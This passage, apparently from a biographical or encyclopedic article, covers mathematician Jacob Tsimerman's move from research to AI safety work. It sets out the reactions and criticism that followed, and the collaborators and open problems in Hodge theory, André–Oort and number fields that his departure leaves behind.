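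In early May, Tsimerman replied on X to the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had been discussing how much of mathematical research is problem solving. Tsimerman said he spends almost all his time on it. He expected the search for new problems after a proof of Zilber–Pink to be disorienting, exhausting and not always fun, according to 量子位. Until now, a given field has rarely had to go through such a search. If machines solve problems faster than people can, many mathematicians who enjoy problem solving may no longer want to do mathematics, which he considers a serious loss.

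He had also reassessed his career at earlier milestones. He stopped entering competitions after his perfect score at the 2004 Olympiad because he had nothing left to win. As a graduate student he interned for two months at the trading firm Jane Street, but preferred the longer, freer projects of research. This time he has been less sure that he would choose mathematics again, and on the TOE podcast he spoke of grieving for it as he left.

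### Reactions

The German science magazine Spektrum reported that Tsimerman's decision to withdraw from mathematical research drew harsh criticism. One objection is that the move wastes his talent. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman's answer is in effect that AI safety needs mathematicians because it lacks ideas, and finding ideas is their work. It is not yet known whether skill in Hodge theory carries over to neural networks, and the institute's first semester has yet to test this. His record gives some reason for hope, since he proved Griffiths' conjecture by applying methods from number theory and logic in a field that was new to him.

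Others saw a contradiction in his choice of employer, because he believes that AI could cause human extinction and has joined a company that is building it. He told the Toronto Star that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he can do the most about it from inside a machine learning laboratory. On 28 July, five days after announcing the move, he also welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. Working inside a company gives him access to its models and engineers, but not the power to stop a project. An institute with separate funding makes his research less dependent on one employer.

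Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, offered an explanation for the move. He wrote that nobody can win a bigger prize in mathematics than the Fields Medal, and that for a competitive person the trouble is both that AI agents may win and that "the game is now being played very differently". Tsimerman describes his own motives in similar terms. He told Quanta Magazine that talk of truth and beauty applies when one looks at mathematics from a distance, but that up close "you just want to win".

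Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a response to AI that reserves credit for mathematical results to humans. Tsimerman discussed his disagreements with it on the TOE podcast, along with the ethics of giving a small elite access to the best AI models and whether a proof still counts if no one can understand it.

### What the move interrupts

The theorems that won him the medal were complete years before the move. His papers from 2024 and 2025 were also public by then, but several of them are still preprints, as is the 2021 proof of André–Oort for all Shimura varieties. Tsimerman and his co-authors, or the co-authors alone, will have to make any revisions that referees request.

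Hodge theory was Tsimerman's most active area, and he did nearly all of this work with Benjamin Bakker of the University of Illinois Chicago. Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe are the obvious people to continue the work on universal covers. Bruno Klingler had already taken the study of Hodge loci further with Gregorio Baldi and Emmanuel Ullmo, without Tsimerman. New people have also started working on the compactifications, and since the second proof by Hu, Liu and Shen, that subject no longer depends on its original authors or their methods. Tsimerman and his co-authors left the geometric meaning of the points added at the boundary partly unexplained.

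**Special points and transcendence.** Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar co-wrote the general proof of the André–Oort conjecture with Tsimerman. Pila and Tsimerman were still collaborating in 2026, when they applied Ax's theorem to first-order differential equations. Shankar also worked with Tsimerman and Bakker on reducing exceptional Shimura varieties modulo primes. Madapusi and Youcis have since studied these reductions independently, using p-adic methods. In moving to AI safety, Tsimerman leaves open a question from the André–Oort paper, whether the intrinsic norms at all but finitely many primes come from a single set of integral equations.

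**Number fields.** Arul Shankar, who works at Toronto, wrote the two quartic papers with Tsimerman. He is not the Shankar who co-authored the work on André–Oort. He and Tsimerman finished the project they set out to do. The obvious next step would be a formula with a sharp cutoff, but their method does not give one. Manjul Bhargava, Takashi Taniguchi and Frank Thorne, who have all worked on the second term for cubic fields, also know the techniques.

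Other famous problems in these areas were open when he left, but he was not close to solving them. He has worked on Zilber–Pink for much of his career, but Daw, Orr and Papas proved the recent height bounds for curves. His theorem with Bakker and Brunebarbe does not answer Shafarevich's question for fundamental groups without suitable linear representations, which seems to need different ideas. His main contribution to the conjecture on torsion in class groups dates from 2017. His departure leaves one fewer strong mathematician working on these three problems.

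The effect on students is harder to judge. He has not taken new ones in the usual way, and it is unclear how many he still supervises. Toronto still has several specialists in neighbouring subjects, including Arul Shankar and Michael Groechenig. Groechenig co-wrote the appendix to the André–Oort paper and is vice-chair of the mathematics department on the university's Mississauga campus. In Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?*, published a week after OpenAI's October release, he calls the situation ironic because AI would not exist without the knowledge mathematicians have maintained over generations.
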